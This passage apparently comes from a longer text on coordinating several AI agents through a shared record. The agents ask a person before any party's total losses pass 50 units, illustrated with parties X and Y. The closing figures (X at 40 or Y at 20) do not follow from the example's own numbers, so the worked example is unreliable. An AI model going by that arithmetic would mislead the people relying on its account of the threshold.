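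A shared record would let the agents refer only the cases that need a person's attention. Suppose agents must ask a person before they raise any party's total losses above 50 units. In the example with X and Y, the first agent takes 30 from X and the second takes 30 from Y without asking anyone. The third agent must ask, because taking 30 more from either party would bring that party's losses to 60. The person can then see that another loss would leave X at 40 or Y at 20.
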